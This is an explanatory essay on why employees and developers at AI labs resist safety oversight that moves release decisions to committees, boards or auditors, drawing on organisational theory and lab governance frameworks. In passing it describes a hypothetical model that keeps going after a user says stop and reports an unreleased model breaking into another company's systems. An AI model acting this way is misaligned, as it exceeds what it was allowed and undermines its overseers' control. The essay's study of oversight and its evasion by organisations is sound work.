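# Why employees and developers resist safety oversight that takes decisions out of their hands

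## What it means to move a decision to an overseer

Under safety oversight, a person or body other than the decision-maker, called the overseer, can inspect, question, delay or block a decision. The practice is old and very common. A pharmacist checks a doctor's prescription before the patient gets the drug, and a supervisor checks a bank's balance sheet. In frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable general AI models), advisers and committees review a finished model before the public can use it.

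Some oversight is only advisory. A colleague reads the test results and gives her opinion, but the person in charge still decides. Other oversight transfers all or part of the decision to someone else. People who would lose a decision this way often oppose the change. Whether they oppose it because of what they would lose and whether their objections have merit are separate questions, and answering either requires knowing exactly what has been transferred.

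Moving a decision to an overseer means transferring a decision right, which is the recognised authority to make a particular choice, such as approving a release. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides decision-making into four steps: proposing a course of action (initiation), choosing which proposals go ahead (ratification), carrying them out (implementation), and measuring and rewarding the performance of the people responsible (monitoring). The paper calls initiation and implementation decision management, and ratification and monitoring decision control. In a firm run by its founder, one person may do all four. Fama and Jensen argue that where managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, the organisations that survive give decision management and decision control to different people, because managers could otherwise serve their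 own interests at the owners' expense.

The theory is about money, but it carries over to safety fairly well, since the people who release a risky product usually bear only a small part of the harm it might do. It also shows that a developer can lose only part of a decision. If she must get a release past a committee, she still proposes it and does the work, but she loses the power to ratify it.

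The same theory contains a research lead's best reply. Some knowledge is hard to pass on, and where one or a few people hold nearly all of it, Fama and Jensen find it efficient to let them both manage and control decisions, provided they also own the results. Even a research lead who knows her model better than anyone else does not meet the ownership condition.

### Four strengths and two positions

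The weakest form of oversight is advice, which the decision-maker must hear but need not follow. Inspection adds a right to see test results, records or the system itself, and often a right to report on them. A bad report can hurt a company a good deal, but it can't block a decision. If approval is required, the company can't go ahead until the overseer agrees. A veto lets the overseer stop a decision, even one that everyone else has already approved.

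Required approval and a veto both let an overseer stop an action, but they differ when the overseer does nothing. Under required approval, the developer can't proceed without a signature, so a slow or understaffed overseer can delay the developer for weeks without ever objecting. Under a veto, the developer can proceed unless the overseer objects. For someone trying to ship a product, needing a signature every week may be a greater nuisance than a veto, even though the veto may look like the greater power on paper.

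*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about who can halt an AI system, defines control more strictly. It requires identifiable people who can prevent or interrupt an action in time to change the outcome, so warning, auditing, publishing and recommending do not count. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions and therefore have an interest in the remedies they propose, but the difference between warning and stopping does not depend on that interest.

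Their account of bank supervision complicates the ranking. A bank supervisor can start with a question, move on to a warning and then an order, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. The question carries weight because the bank knows what can come after it. An inspector who can call on someone with a veto therefore has more power than the word "inspection" suggests. Supervision can also be weaker than the supervisor's formal powers suggest. The Swiss supervisor, for example, voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

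An overseer may sit outside the team but inside the organisation, as a company's safety committee does, or outside the organisation altogether. Outside overseers do not necessarily have more power. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company behind ChatGPT "may" ask external experts for their views, so their role is advisory and the company chooses whether to consult them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its own main procedures. That text predates Anthropic's rewrite of the policy in February 2026. Even embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access to its systems and staff, can only inspect unless a contract gives them more power.

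### What there is to lose, and to gain

A person's stake in a decision is what they would lose if it moved to an overseer. *Resistance to Change* (Kanter, 2021), a Harvard Business School worksheet, lists loss of control first among the reasons people resist change. This is the fear that they will lose influence or authority, and Kanter adds that it "might be valid or invalid".

When a decision moves to an overseer, the developer most obviously loses authority. Their standing is also at stake, because colleagues who used to take the developer's judgement as sufficient now see that the company does not. In skilled occupations this affects professional autonomy, the claim to judge one's own work. The developer also spends time waiting and writing things up for people who were not there. Income is at stake too if a bonus or shareholding depends on the launch.

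The least obvious thing people can lose to oversight is protection from blame. Without oversight, a decision can come out of a meeting with nobody clearly responsible for it, which a written record prevents. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the name of anyone who overrides a warning to be "on the page". A developer can also be worse off if she still answers for the launch date but no longer controls it.

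But she can gain too, because an overseer who approved the release shares responsibility for it. Under the scheme Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, the record also defends a reasonable decision that turned out badly, because reviewers would consider what the decider knew and how she answered the warnings, not only the result. The researchers also argue that public trust brings in business, since a hospital or a bank is more likely to buy from a lab that can say who checked the product. They give no sales figures to support this, and they concede that if buyers never ask who checked it, the first company to accept checks bears the cost and gets nothing in return.

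They also warn that too much personal exposure to blame pushes people towards whatever is easiest to defend. Their example is the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Overseers face this pressure as much as developers do. A committee that would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a good product has a reason to refuse approval that has little to do with safety, and a developer who complains of this is not just protecting her own authority.

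### An invented example: the Friday release

In a hypothetical case, a research lead at an AI company wants to release a model on Friday. Her team has worked on it for nine months, her bonus depends on the quarter's launches, and she expects a rival to release something similar the week after. On Tuesday, a tester finds that in about one in 200 long tasks, the model continues after the user tells it to stop. The lead thinks a small patch will fix this, but the tester wants two more weeks. Each version of the case keeps these facts and changes only the overseer.

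**An advisory safety team** reads the tester's report and recommends waiting. The lead makes the decision, and she releases on Friday. Others can delay her only by persuading her. She has lost a few hours and is a little easier to blame, because there is now a written record that she went ahead despite the warning. The safety team has lost some of its standing by giving advice she did not take.

The nearest real arrangement concerns decisions made higher up a company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model and makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision. A research lead there would not hold that decision in the first place. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which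 "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'" and so cannot even delay a decision. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into another AI company's systems, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting this framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model could advance to each new stage, and the resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, wording that does not give the group a veto.

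Suppose the release will go ahead on Friday unless an internal committee vetoes it. On Thursday the committee delays it for two weeks. The lead proposed the release and will still carry it out, but the choice is no longer hers. She loses two weeks, perhaps her bonus, and some standing with a team that had planned a party. The committee has taken on a risk too, since it will look foolish if the rival ships on time and nothing goes wrong. The chief executive has also lost control over the decision, unless he can overrule the committee, in which case it only advises.

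In this case, the chief executive decides whether to launch, but he loses the final say because a board committee can reverse him. The directors meet the following Wednesday, so either the launch waits for them or they may have to undo it. The lead loses both the decision and the chance to argue her own case, because executives present her model and patch without her in the room.

OpenAI's board has a body of roughly this kind, the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* named Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. The other members included a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI lets the board reverse a decision where necessary. But company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, so the directors learn about a model largely from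 the people whose decision they are checking. Anthropic's older policy gave its board a smaller role at the moment of release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes text under which the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy would share a decision to deploy with the board and a separate trust "before moving forward", but would not need their approval.

**An outside auditor whom the law requires.** Suppose a statute forbids companies to release a model this capable until an accredited auditor certifies it. The auditor has other clients and needs five weeks. The company decides only whether to apply and what to fix, the auditor decides whether to certify the model, and the legislature has already set the standard for passing. The lead can no longer release on Friday, the internal committee no longer makes the final decision, and the chief executive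 no longer controls the schedule. People who disagreed under the other arrangements now share an interest, and the company is likely to object officially, through its lawyers.

An external overseer can make a lab's rivals wait for approval too, which no internal body could do. As Rosenbacke and colleagues note, each lab can slow its own pace but not that of the others. A weaker statute that required only an annual report would leave the decision with the lab.

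Outsiders can sometimes gain control over a company's decision without a statute. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, with officials approving access customer by customer. Although this was formally a request, it came close to required approval in practice.

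### What counts as resistance

Resistance is conduct that opposes, delays or narrows a control, or makes it ineffective. It may be open or hidden, and may come from one person or a whole workforce. Management writers have tended to use the word more narrowly. *Understanding and Addressing Resistance to Organizational Change* gives the usual definition, taken from a 1997 article by Agocs, as the behaviour of employees who do not support changes that management wishes to make. It notes that several scholars dispute this definition. The definition fits safety oversight badly because management is often about to lose the decision, and a chief executive who lobbies against the auditor is also resisting.

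It also makes resistance sound like a defect in the staff. Dent and Goldberg (1999), in *Challenging Resistance to Change*, traced the term to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who used it to mean a force in a whole system that acted on managers and employees equally. People kept using the term without that context and came to believe that staff resist change and managers must overcome them. Dent and Goldberg think this belief itself hinders change.

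In the Friday case, the lead could object openly by writing to the chief executive that the committee should not have a veto. She could delay by accepting the committee in principle but proposing that it start with the next model. Narrowing the scope is less conspicuous, since everyone agrees that the committee should review "major" releases and the team then classifies this one as minor. OpenAI gave its Safety Advisory Group the final ruling on whether doubtful cases are covered, which at least keeps the team that wants to ship from deciding.

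Sociologists use the term decoupling for compliance on paper, where a control formally exists but has no effect. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a stop authority whose triggers are drafted so that none is ever met, and objections that are logged only after the decision, when they can no longer change it. The most visible form of resistance is a collective threat to leave, which depends on the staff being hard to replace. Companies can make a similar threat. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a lab facing a stop to years of work can withdraw from its contract with the overseer or move the work to another jurisdiction.

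Resistance is easy to confuse with disagreement on the merits. When OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within what the user has authorised and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Competent people can strike that balance differently. The invented research lead is disagreeing about the model if she tells the committee that one failure in two hundred is tolerable and then abides by its answer, but she is resisting the control if she says the committee has no business asking. The same email may well do both. One rough test for resistance is whether she still objects after the committee has corrected its mistakes, though even then she may have a sound reason, such as knowledge that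 she cannot pass on in a two-hour meeting.

Some employees want more oversight, including whistleblowers, who ask for it when they report a breach. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations of it. Staff can also press for caution without reporting a breach. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra because of security concerns its own researchers had voiced. Developers therefore have different interests in oversight, and a theory that predicts all of them will fight every control is wrong.

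Two questions remain: whether the people with the most to lose resist the most, and whether they are wrong to resist. Researchers can study the first by measuring what people stand to lose and how they behave, but surveys detect open objection far more easily than quiet efforts to narrow the oversight. The second is harder to answer because when an overseer blocks a release, nobody observes the harm or good the release would have done.

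## Theories that explain resistance by lost power

A person can have power over a decision without having the right to make it. A factory manager may decide when a machine should run, but if only one mechanic can repair it, the manager needs the mechanic's goodwill. Theories of lost power treat resistance as the defence of a position that other people depend on, whether or not the organisation chart shows that dependence.

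In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), the French sociologist Michel Crozier described maintenance workers who gained power from machine breakdowns. His fieldwork included several factories of the French state tobacco monopoly, according to *Michel Crozier's Long March*, an account of how he came to write the book. Rules settled nearly everything in the factories. For instance, seniority determined who worked at which machine. Breakdowns were the one important event that no rule could settle. When a machine stopped, the production workers had to wait for one of the shop's dozen or so maintenance workers, and the foreman did not know enough to judge how long the repair should take. The maintenance workers protected this advantage by passing on their knowledge by word of mouth, and drawings and instructions for the machines disappeared from the workshops.

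The maintenance workers in Crozier's case had no formal authority to lose, but a repair manual would have let other people check their work. The case therefore predicts that a group will resist inspection, as well as a veto, wherever inspection exposes knowledge the group had kept to itself.

In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a later chapter of the book, Crozier contrasted this view with that of earlier sociologists who had attributed resistance to feelings. He argued that each member of an organisation has their own strategy. He also described a "vicious circle" in which managers impose rules, people resist them, and managers respond with more rules. From the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner he took the observation that supervisors and subordinates both bargain with rules, because either side can insist on a rule or let it lapse. A safety team bargains in this way when it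 holds up a release over a form it ignored last month.

Crozier said that his findings applied directly only to the organisations he had studied, and he had chosen two that everyone already considered bureaucratic. The people who impose controls also compete for power. Colmellere, of Paris-Saclay University, describes an industrial workshop where managers put the repair of a device at risk by using it to restore their own authority, so an employee who complains that a new control is really about who is in charge may be right.

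Hickson, Hinings and colleagues turned observations of this kind into a general theory in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971). They argued that a department's power rises with how well it copes with uncertainty on behalf of others, how central its work is, and how hard it is to replace. Its work is more central when more departments depend on it and when the organisation would suffer sooner if it stopped. A sales department in an erratic market becomes powerful only if it can keep orders steady for the factory, because facing uncertainty is not enough to bring power.

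In an AI company, the team that built a model may be the only people who can tell whether it is safe. An outside evaluator who can judge this independently makes the team easier to replace, even if the evaluator can't block anything. We would therefore expect the team to resist this evaluator more than one who only reads the team's own results. In 1974, Hinings and colleagues measured the three conditions in 28 departments of seven organisations and found that coping with uncertainty was most closely associated with power. They did not measure how strongly departments resist losing power.

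### The overseer as a rival for the work

Skilled occupations defend their control over their own work. In *Profession of Medicine* (1970), the sociologist Eliot Freidson argued that this autonomy sets professions apart. The state lets a profession control the content of its work and keeps outsiders from judging it. Freidson distinguished that content from the terms of employment. A salaried doctor may have little say over her pay or hours but still decide how to treat a patient. On this theory, professionals will give way over budgets sooner than over technical judgement, and will accept review by colleagues sooner than review by outsiders. A surgeon who rejects a checklist from the hospital's administrators fits the theory if she would accept the same list from other surgeons.

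Freidson was critical of this arrangement. He found that doctors who disapproved of a colleague's work usually talked to him or stopped sending him patients, and rarely did more. Doctors could sincerely believe in self-regulation even when it protected patients poorly. The theory also fits AI developers only loosely, since they need no licence and no professional body can strike them off. A research lead's autonomy depends on her employer's trust, which the employer can withdraw.

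Andrew Abbott added competition between occupations to these theories. *The System of Professions* (1988) is a history of occupations competing for jurisdiction, his word for a recognised claim to a kind of task. The clergy, for example, once dealt with people's personal troubles, but lost much of that work to neurologists and then psychiatrists. Since the tasks are limited, one occupation gains at another's expense. A safety evaluator who judges whether a model is fit for release is claiming a task that the research lead thought was part of her job. The two will then argue over competence. She will say the evaluator does not understand the model, the evaluator will say nobody can fairly assess their own work, and either could be correct.

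Such contests can end in a compromise, with one occupation only advising the other. Abbott thought an advisory role could be the start of a takeover, which gives the research lead a reason to object even to a team that cannot overrule her. This idea also makes his theory harder to refute, because it can always explain resistance from people with nothing to lose now by what they might lose later.

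### The accountants who kept their ledgers

Markus (1980), in *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation*, traced one of these contests from start to finish. It involved a management information system (MIS) that collected financial data for a chemical and energy company with sales above $3 billion. She reconstructed the system's history from interviews and internal letters.

Before the new system, accountants in each division kept their records however they liked and sent head office a summary. They could explain anything odd before their superiors saw it. The new system put every transaction into a single database that head office controlled. The divisional accountants still had to enter the data, but the system produced the summaries, and accountants at head office could look into a division's figures whenever they wished.

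The technology did not require this, since the company had bought a software package that matched the old arrangement, with summaries coming up from the divisions. A team drawn entirely from corporate accounting and data processing then spent more than two and a half years modifying it, and replaced the divisional databases with a corporate one. The head of corporate accounting was a rival of the divisions' chief accountant and depended on him for all his data. The corporate accounting staff suspected the divisions of lying to them, and a divisional accountant conceded that there may have been "some withholding of data on our side".

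The system started in the largest division in January 1975, and by October an accountant there was complaining in writing that its only benefit was more detailed information. Another division kept its old ledgers alongside the new system, which took twice the effort. When the two sets of figures disagreed, the division said the ledgers were right. This lasted two years, until somebody carried the ledgers away. In August 1977 the first accountant wrote again that the system was now "running people rather than people utilizing the system". The corporate accountants were delighted with the system and surprised at the "troublemakers".

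Markus published a better-known version of the case in 1983, in which she compared explanations that attributed the resistance to the people, to the system, or to the interaction of the system with the distribution of power in the company. The system was often down, reports came late, and an accountant could wait a week to learn that he had posted a transaction to an account that did not exist. By March 1978 the company had moved the system to a larger computer and simplified data entry. If these faults had caused the resistance, it should have faded. A year later the divisional accountants had grudgingly accepted the system for balance sheets and taxes, but they still opposed using it to report profits to management, where they had most to lose.

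The company also moved accountants in and out of the divisions, which tested whether their personalities caused the resistance. According to LibreTexts' *Positivist Case Research Exemplar*, a textbook account of the 1983 article, resistance persisted and in some cases grew. One accountant who had helped design the system and argued for it at head office began to resist it after he moved to a division.

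This is the best evidence in the case, because the man's position changed while he and the system stayed the same. But he is only one person, and his view may have changed because he discovered the system's faults by having to use it, or because he adopted his new colleagues' opinions. As LibreTexts points out, Markus did not test the power explanation directly. She rejected two rival explanations and kept the third, which is sound reasoning only if there are no others.

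In 1980, Markus also considered one other explanation, that people resist systems they had no part in designing. It fits the accountants well enough, since nobody had asked the divisions for their views until 1974. But she argued that excluding them was itself a use of power. Anyone set on a particular result has a reason to keep others out of the design, and people who expect no influence have little reason to take part.

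Her account makes more exact predictions than "people dislike losing power". Resistance should grow with the size of the loss and its importance to the person. Losing control over data should matter more than gaining access to it, so a division will not be content with more reports in exchange. Resistance should also be weaker when the power goes to a superior than when it goes to a department of equal rank, because most employees accept that a superior may control them.

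### Leaving, complaining and organising

Losing power gives people a motive to resist, but what they do about it depends on their options. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving an organisation (exit) from complaining in order to change it (voice). He used the distinction to explain why the Nigerian railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. He argued that the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people who might have forced them to improve.

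An employee facing a new overseer can leave more easily if she has a good alternative job, and her complaints carry more force because managers know she can go. Loyalty makes her less likely to leave, which gives her complaints more time to work. This suggests that employees who are hard to replace will resist openly, as when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened in a November 2023 letter to leave unless the board resigned. Those who can neither leave nor safely complain are more likely to comply only in appearance. The same reasoning applies to employees who want more oversight. If the most worried of them resign, the company loses its strongest internal advocates of caution.

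The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group with a common interest often fails to pursue it, because each member gets the benefit whether or not he contributes. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily. The political scientist James Q. Wilson applied this to law in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). When a rule puts heavy costs on a few firms and spreads its benefits thinly over the public, the firms have a strong reason to fight it, while the public has little reason to defend it.

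A safety delay can cost one employee far more than it saves any single user. In an invented example, an employee holds $1.5 million in shares of an AI company, and an overseer wants to delay its next release by three months. The delay would lower the share price by 2%, costing her $30,000. The product has 300 million users, and a failure would cost each of them $100. The delay would cut the chance of that failure from 2% to 1%, saving each user an average of one dollar.

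The company is worth $10 billion, so its shareholders together lose $200 million, while the users together gain $300 million, which makes the delay worth having on these figures. Yet the employee could reasonably spend weeks opposing it, and hardly any of the 300 million users would spend ten minutes supporting it to gain a dollar. If 500 of her colleagues have the same holding, they stand to lose $15 million between them, and unlike the users, they already meet at work.

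Now suppose the delay would reduce the chance of failure only from 2% to 1.5%. The users gain 50 cents each, or $150 million in all, which is less than the shareholders lose, so the delay is no longer worthwhile. But the employee still loses $30,000 and has the same reason to fight it, so how hard she fights is no evidence of whether she is right.

Her shares also give her some interest in safety. If the failure would bankrupt the company, making it one percentage point less likely is worth about $15,000 to her, half of what the delay costs her. So Fama and Jensen's condition that decision-makers should own the results has some merit, but in this example ownership isn't enough to make her favor the delay.

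Wilson thought the concentrated interest sometimes lost. Car makers had more at stake in safety rules than any individual driver, but Congress passed the rules in 1966, after the campaigner Ralph Nader had made the dangers widely known. Wilson argued that such laws need someone willing to act for the scattered public, and that a scandal makes them easier to pass.

### Explaining too much

All these theories share the weakness that almost any conduct can look like the defence of power in hindsight. A second case in Markus's paper shows how easily this happens. A manufacturer put two plants into a new division and gave its headquarters a planning system that tracked both. The Athens plant cast machine parts, and the Capital City plant finished them. Both would lose some independence to headquarters, but Capital City would also learn when Athens was going to be late. Capital City adopted the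 system eagerly. Athens kept using its own system and updated the new one so rarely that headquarters found bad data in its reports.

The theory fits the evidence up to this point. In early 1979, however, most of the production controllers at Athens began to use the new system properly. Markus concludes that the system now gave them a power advantage, because business had picked up, there were too many orders for them to schedule in their heads, and whatever helps people cope with uncertainty gives them power. A simpler reading is that the system had become useful. If every reason to use a tool counts as a gain in power, no observation could contradict the theory.

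Capital City raises another difficulty, because two successive plant managers there behaved in opposite ways. The first kept reports secret in case headquarters demanded to see them, and told his staff "don't breathe a word of this to headquarters". His successor took it as a personal challenge to modernise the plant's information systems. The company had reorganised in the meantime, so their situations were not identical, but the difference still looks largely personal, which is the kind of explanation the accountants' case had seemed to rule out. Levine and Rossmoore make a related complaint in *Politics and the Function of Power in a Case Study of IT*, that research on power in technology projects lacks a model of power connecting the individual to the wider organisation.

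Researchers can test these theories by measuring beforehand what each person stands to lose. To identify winners and losers in advance, Markus suggests comparing who holds power before a system arrives with who would hold it if everyone used the system exactly as designed, but she reconstructed her own cases afterwards. A proper test of safety oversight would record, before anyone announces the new control, what each person decides, what only they know, and how much of their money depends on the schedule. The researcher would then predict who will resist, and someone who has not seen the predictions would record what people do. A failed prediction could still be explained away, because Markus allows that people may misjudge their losses or think it unwise to show their opposition.

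Few researchers have taken up the task. Hansen, Lyytinen and Markus (2006), in *The Legacy of "Power and Politics" in Disciplinary Discourse*, examined 307 works that cite the 1983 article. Only 13 made it central to their argument, and the rest seldom questioned or developed its theory, so these citations have added very little to the evidence. Many of the works cited it for the view that resistance is simply bad, although the article says that resistance can protect an organisation from a harmful system.

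Powerful people who welcome oversight are harder for these theories to explain. They may want someone to share the blame, or they may expect the rules to burden smaller rivals more than themselves. They may also expect to gain influence over the overseer. Crozier recounts Philip Selznick's 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency that gave its opponents seats on policy-making bodies. Selznick called this co-optation, and the agency did give up some control, since outside interests got a share in its decisions. All these motives are compatible with a theory of power. But some executives may simply think the product is dangerous and want help judging it. Insisting that they must be gaining power in some hidden way repeats the mistake about Athens.

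### What the evidence can check

If stakes drive resistance, people with more to lose from the same control should oppose it more than colleagues who have less to lose but agree with them about the danger. Without that agreement, a link between shareholding and opposition at an AI company, for example, would prove little, because early employees may both own more shares and know more about its models. If the theory is right, moving someone from the development team to the safety team, or back, should also change how they feel about the control. The accountant who changed sides is one such case, but a convincing test would need many.

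If these theories are right, a veto should also provoke more opposition than advice does. Outside inspectors who can reach their own conclusions should meet more opposition than those who rely on the team's reports, even if neither can stop a release. Correcting a control's faults should stop the complaints about those faults, but the opposition should continue.

The theories differ on who should do the overseeing. Markus expects people to accept control by a superior more readily than control by a department of equal rank, while Freidson expects professionals to prefer the judgement of their peers to that of managers. These views do not directly contradict each other, because a rival department is not the same as a colleague in one's own field, but they have different implications for a company choosing between a safety committee of researchers and one of executives. Studies comparing the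 two kinds of committee could show which theory predicts resistance better.

Finally, if lost power is the only cause of resistance, a developer who gets a full explanation and a fair hearing should resist just as much as one who gets neither, as long as the decision moves to the same overseer in both cases.

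## Theories that explain resistance by how oversight is imposed

Other theories hold that people resist a control because nobody consulted them, nobody gave them reasons, or the overseer treated one team more harshly than another. If so, a lab that avoided these problems could hand a decision to an outsider without much resistance.

### Three kinds of rule at a gypsum plant

In the late 1940s, Alvin Gouldner and his assistants studied a gypsum mine and factory in upstate New York. *Alvin W. Gouldner and Industrial Sociology at Columbia University* (Chriss, 2001) describes a plant where families had worked for generations and supervisors overlooked lateness or a "borrowed" tool. Then senior management sent a new manager, whom Gouldner called Vincent Peele, to raise production. Peele enforced written rules that had long existed, such as the length of the lunch break, and made his managers file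 more reports.

Gouldner, in *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954), sorted the rules at the plant he studied into three types. One was the "mock" rule, which nobody enforced or obeyed. For example, no-smoking signs hung around the plant because the fire insurers wanted them, but the workers smoked anyway. They stopped only when management warned them that a fire inspector was coming.

Workers and managers both supported what Gouldner called a "representative" rule, and his example was safety. The plant had more safety rules than rules of any other kind, and even a minor injury required a report to a safety engineer. Workers supported these rules because they wanted to stay well, which suggests that they did not object to red tape in itself. Managers supported them because they thought a safe plant produced more. When workers thought management was neglecting safety duties, they even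 tried to put those duties into the union contract.

"Punishment-centred" rules were those that one side forced on the other, such as management's ban on absenteeism and the union contract's system of bidding for jobs. *Patterns of Bureaucracy*, a summary of the book by the podcast Talking About Organizations, notes that workers could impose such rules on managers too. Managers punished offenders with reprimands and dismissals, while workers used strikes and mass sick calls. These rules became far more prominent under Peele, and the workers eventually went on a wildcat strike, without their union's approval.

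The safety rules are good evidence that people will tolerate a great deal of control. They are weaker evidence that resistance depends on how control is imposed, because the safety rules and the ban on absence also differed in subject. Everyone at the plant wanted to avoid injury, whereas the ban restricted workers without benefiting them. Adler and Borys (1996), in *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, point out that Gouldner's types depend on whose interests a rule serves, so a rule on a contested matter will be punishment-centred however politely a manager introduces it. They think bad rules often create new conflicts as well.

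The comparison with AI is also less encouraging than it looks, because a factory safety rule protects the worker who follows it, while a rule that delays a model's release mostly protects people other than the developer. The developer bears the burden of the delay, so her position is closer to that of a worker facing a ban on absence. The no-smoking signs may be the most useful warning, since an outside overseer required them and managers ignored them along with the workers.

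Adler and Borys distinguished "enabling" rules, which help people do their work, from "coercive" rules, which force effort or obedience from them. They wanted to explain why some studies had found that formal procedures made employees more alienated and others had found the opposite. In their view, researchers had measured how many rules people had but neglected what kind of rules they were.

At one company, engineers wrote the procedures and employees had to sign them like contracts. A worker complained, "it's not like we get to discuss it with them." Employees quietly worked around the procedures. At the NUMMI car plant in California, which used Toyota's methods, workers timed themselves and wrote detailed procedures with their supervisors. When someone departed from a procedure, the plant considered whether the person needed training or the procedure needed changing.

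A safety review would be enabling in this sense if it gave developers the reasons for each test and a good example of a finished report. But the workers at NUMMI had also gained authority, because the plant had abolished the engineering staff who used to set their methods. A theory of power therefore explains their enthusiasm just as well.

### A fair hearing

Procedural justice is how fair people think the process of making a decision is, apart from its result. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the social psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker distinguished control over the process from control over the decision. They found that people in a dispute would let a third party decide it if they could present their own evidence. Similarly, a research lead under safety oversight would give up the final say but keep the right to argue her case.

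Tom Tyler studied the idea outside the laboratory. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and the courts, and 804 of them again a year later. People who thought these authorities were legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law, and legitimacy mattered more than how likely they thought they were to be caught. People who felt that an officer or judge had treated them fairly also tended to see the authorities as more legitimate, even when the result went against them. Tyler argues that people read their treatment as a sign of their standing, so a respectful hearing and honest reasons show them that the group values them.

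In the Friday case, the committee could let the lead speak, explain why one failure in two hundred is too many, and hold every other team to the same limit. Tyler's theory predicts that she would accept the two-week delay more readily, even though it would last just as long and she would still lose her bonus.

An experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) isolated the effect of being heard. Students did a task for which the experimenter set a target. Some could give their opinion before he set it, some only afterwards, when it could not change the target, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

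This result separates being heard from sharing power. The distinction matters because giving people a say often gives them power too, as Markus argued about the design of computer systems. But if people value a hearing that cannot change anything, an overseer can use one to make a bad decision acceptable. This may not work for long. Robert Folger and colleagues (1979) found that people who had voiced an objection could end up more dissatisfied than people who had not, once they learned that others also thought the outcome unfair. Engineers talk to one another, so a safety committee that hears objections but never changes its decisions will soon become known for it.

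Tyler's findings may not carry over to people who lose the right to make a decision. A driver stopped by the police may be content with a fair hearing because he never had the authority to set his own fine, whereas the research lead used to decide releases herself. Tyler also relied on people's own reports of their obedience. Surveys linking perceived unfairness to misconduct among scientists are closer to the developer's situation, but they also rely on self-reports.

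### Wanting what someone has taken away

Jack Brehm's theory of psychological reactance, set out in a 1966 book, holds that people who believe they are free to do something become motivated to recover that freedom when someone threatens it, and that the forbidden option becomes more attractive to them. In an experiment from the same year, Brehm and colleagues asked students to rate four records and promised them one to keep. When the students who expected to choose for themselves learned that their third favourite was unavailable, they rated it more highly than before.

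When the Miami area banned phosphate detergents in the early 1970s, Michael Mazis and colleagues compared shoppers there with shoppers in Tampa, where the detergents were still on sale. Women in Miami rated the effectiveness of phosphate detergents higher than women in Tampa did.

In the case of the Friday release, only reactance predicts that the veto will change the lead's opinion of the model as well as her opinion of the committee. She would think the model safer or more valuable on Friday than she did on Wednesday. A company could check this by asking her to rate the model before and after the veto. If her rating rose without new evidence, the committee would have some reason to discount her later arguments, but not those she made before the veto.

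Reactance to a restriction can depend on how certain the restriction is. Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons (2012) told people about a new restriction, such as a lower speed limit, that was either certain to take effect or only likely to. People disliked the restriction more when it might still fail, but tended to justify it to themselves when it was certain. This suggests that opposition to an AI law would peak while legislators were still debating it. A theory of power predicts the same peak for a strategic reason, because lobbying is worthwhile only while it can still change the outcome. But the 2012 finding also suggests that opponents would privately become more accepting of the law once it passed, while the strategic explanation gives no reason to expect that.

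A stranger's choice of record or detergent is very different from a decision worth millions of dollars, and these experiments cannot show how long the feeling lasts. But they suggest that a company should avoid announcing a control months before it settles the details.

### Oversight that fails without a fight

Oversight can also fail when everybody says they support it. John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how this happens in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations adopt the committees, job titles and procedures that regulators, investors and the public expect, because they need to look legitimate. Those structures may not suit the work, so the organisation keeps the two separate, which is called decoupling. Managers avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap, and rely on everyone's good faith instead. A hospital director may sincerely believe in the new ethics committee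 and still never send it a difficult case.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman showed how decoupling can change the law itself. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. In a 1992 study of 346 organisations, she found that employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices and written rules, which made their compliance visible and left managers much of their discretion. She and her colleagues later examined 1,024 federal court opinions and found that judges had increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. Employers had thus helped to define what counted as obeying the law without having to defy it.

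Symbolic compliance sometimes has real effects, though. An office that a company creates for show may hire someone who takes the job seriously. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) studied 708 American workplaces over three decades and found that diversity training did little to bring women and minorities into management. Workplaces that made specific people or committees responsible for the result did better. For AI oversight, it seems more useful to ask who is accountable for a bad release than to count the policies.

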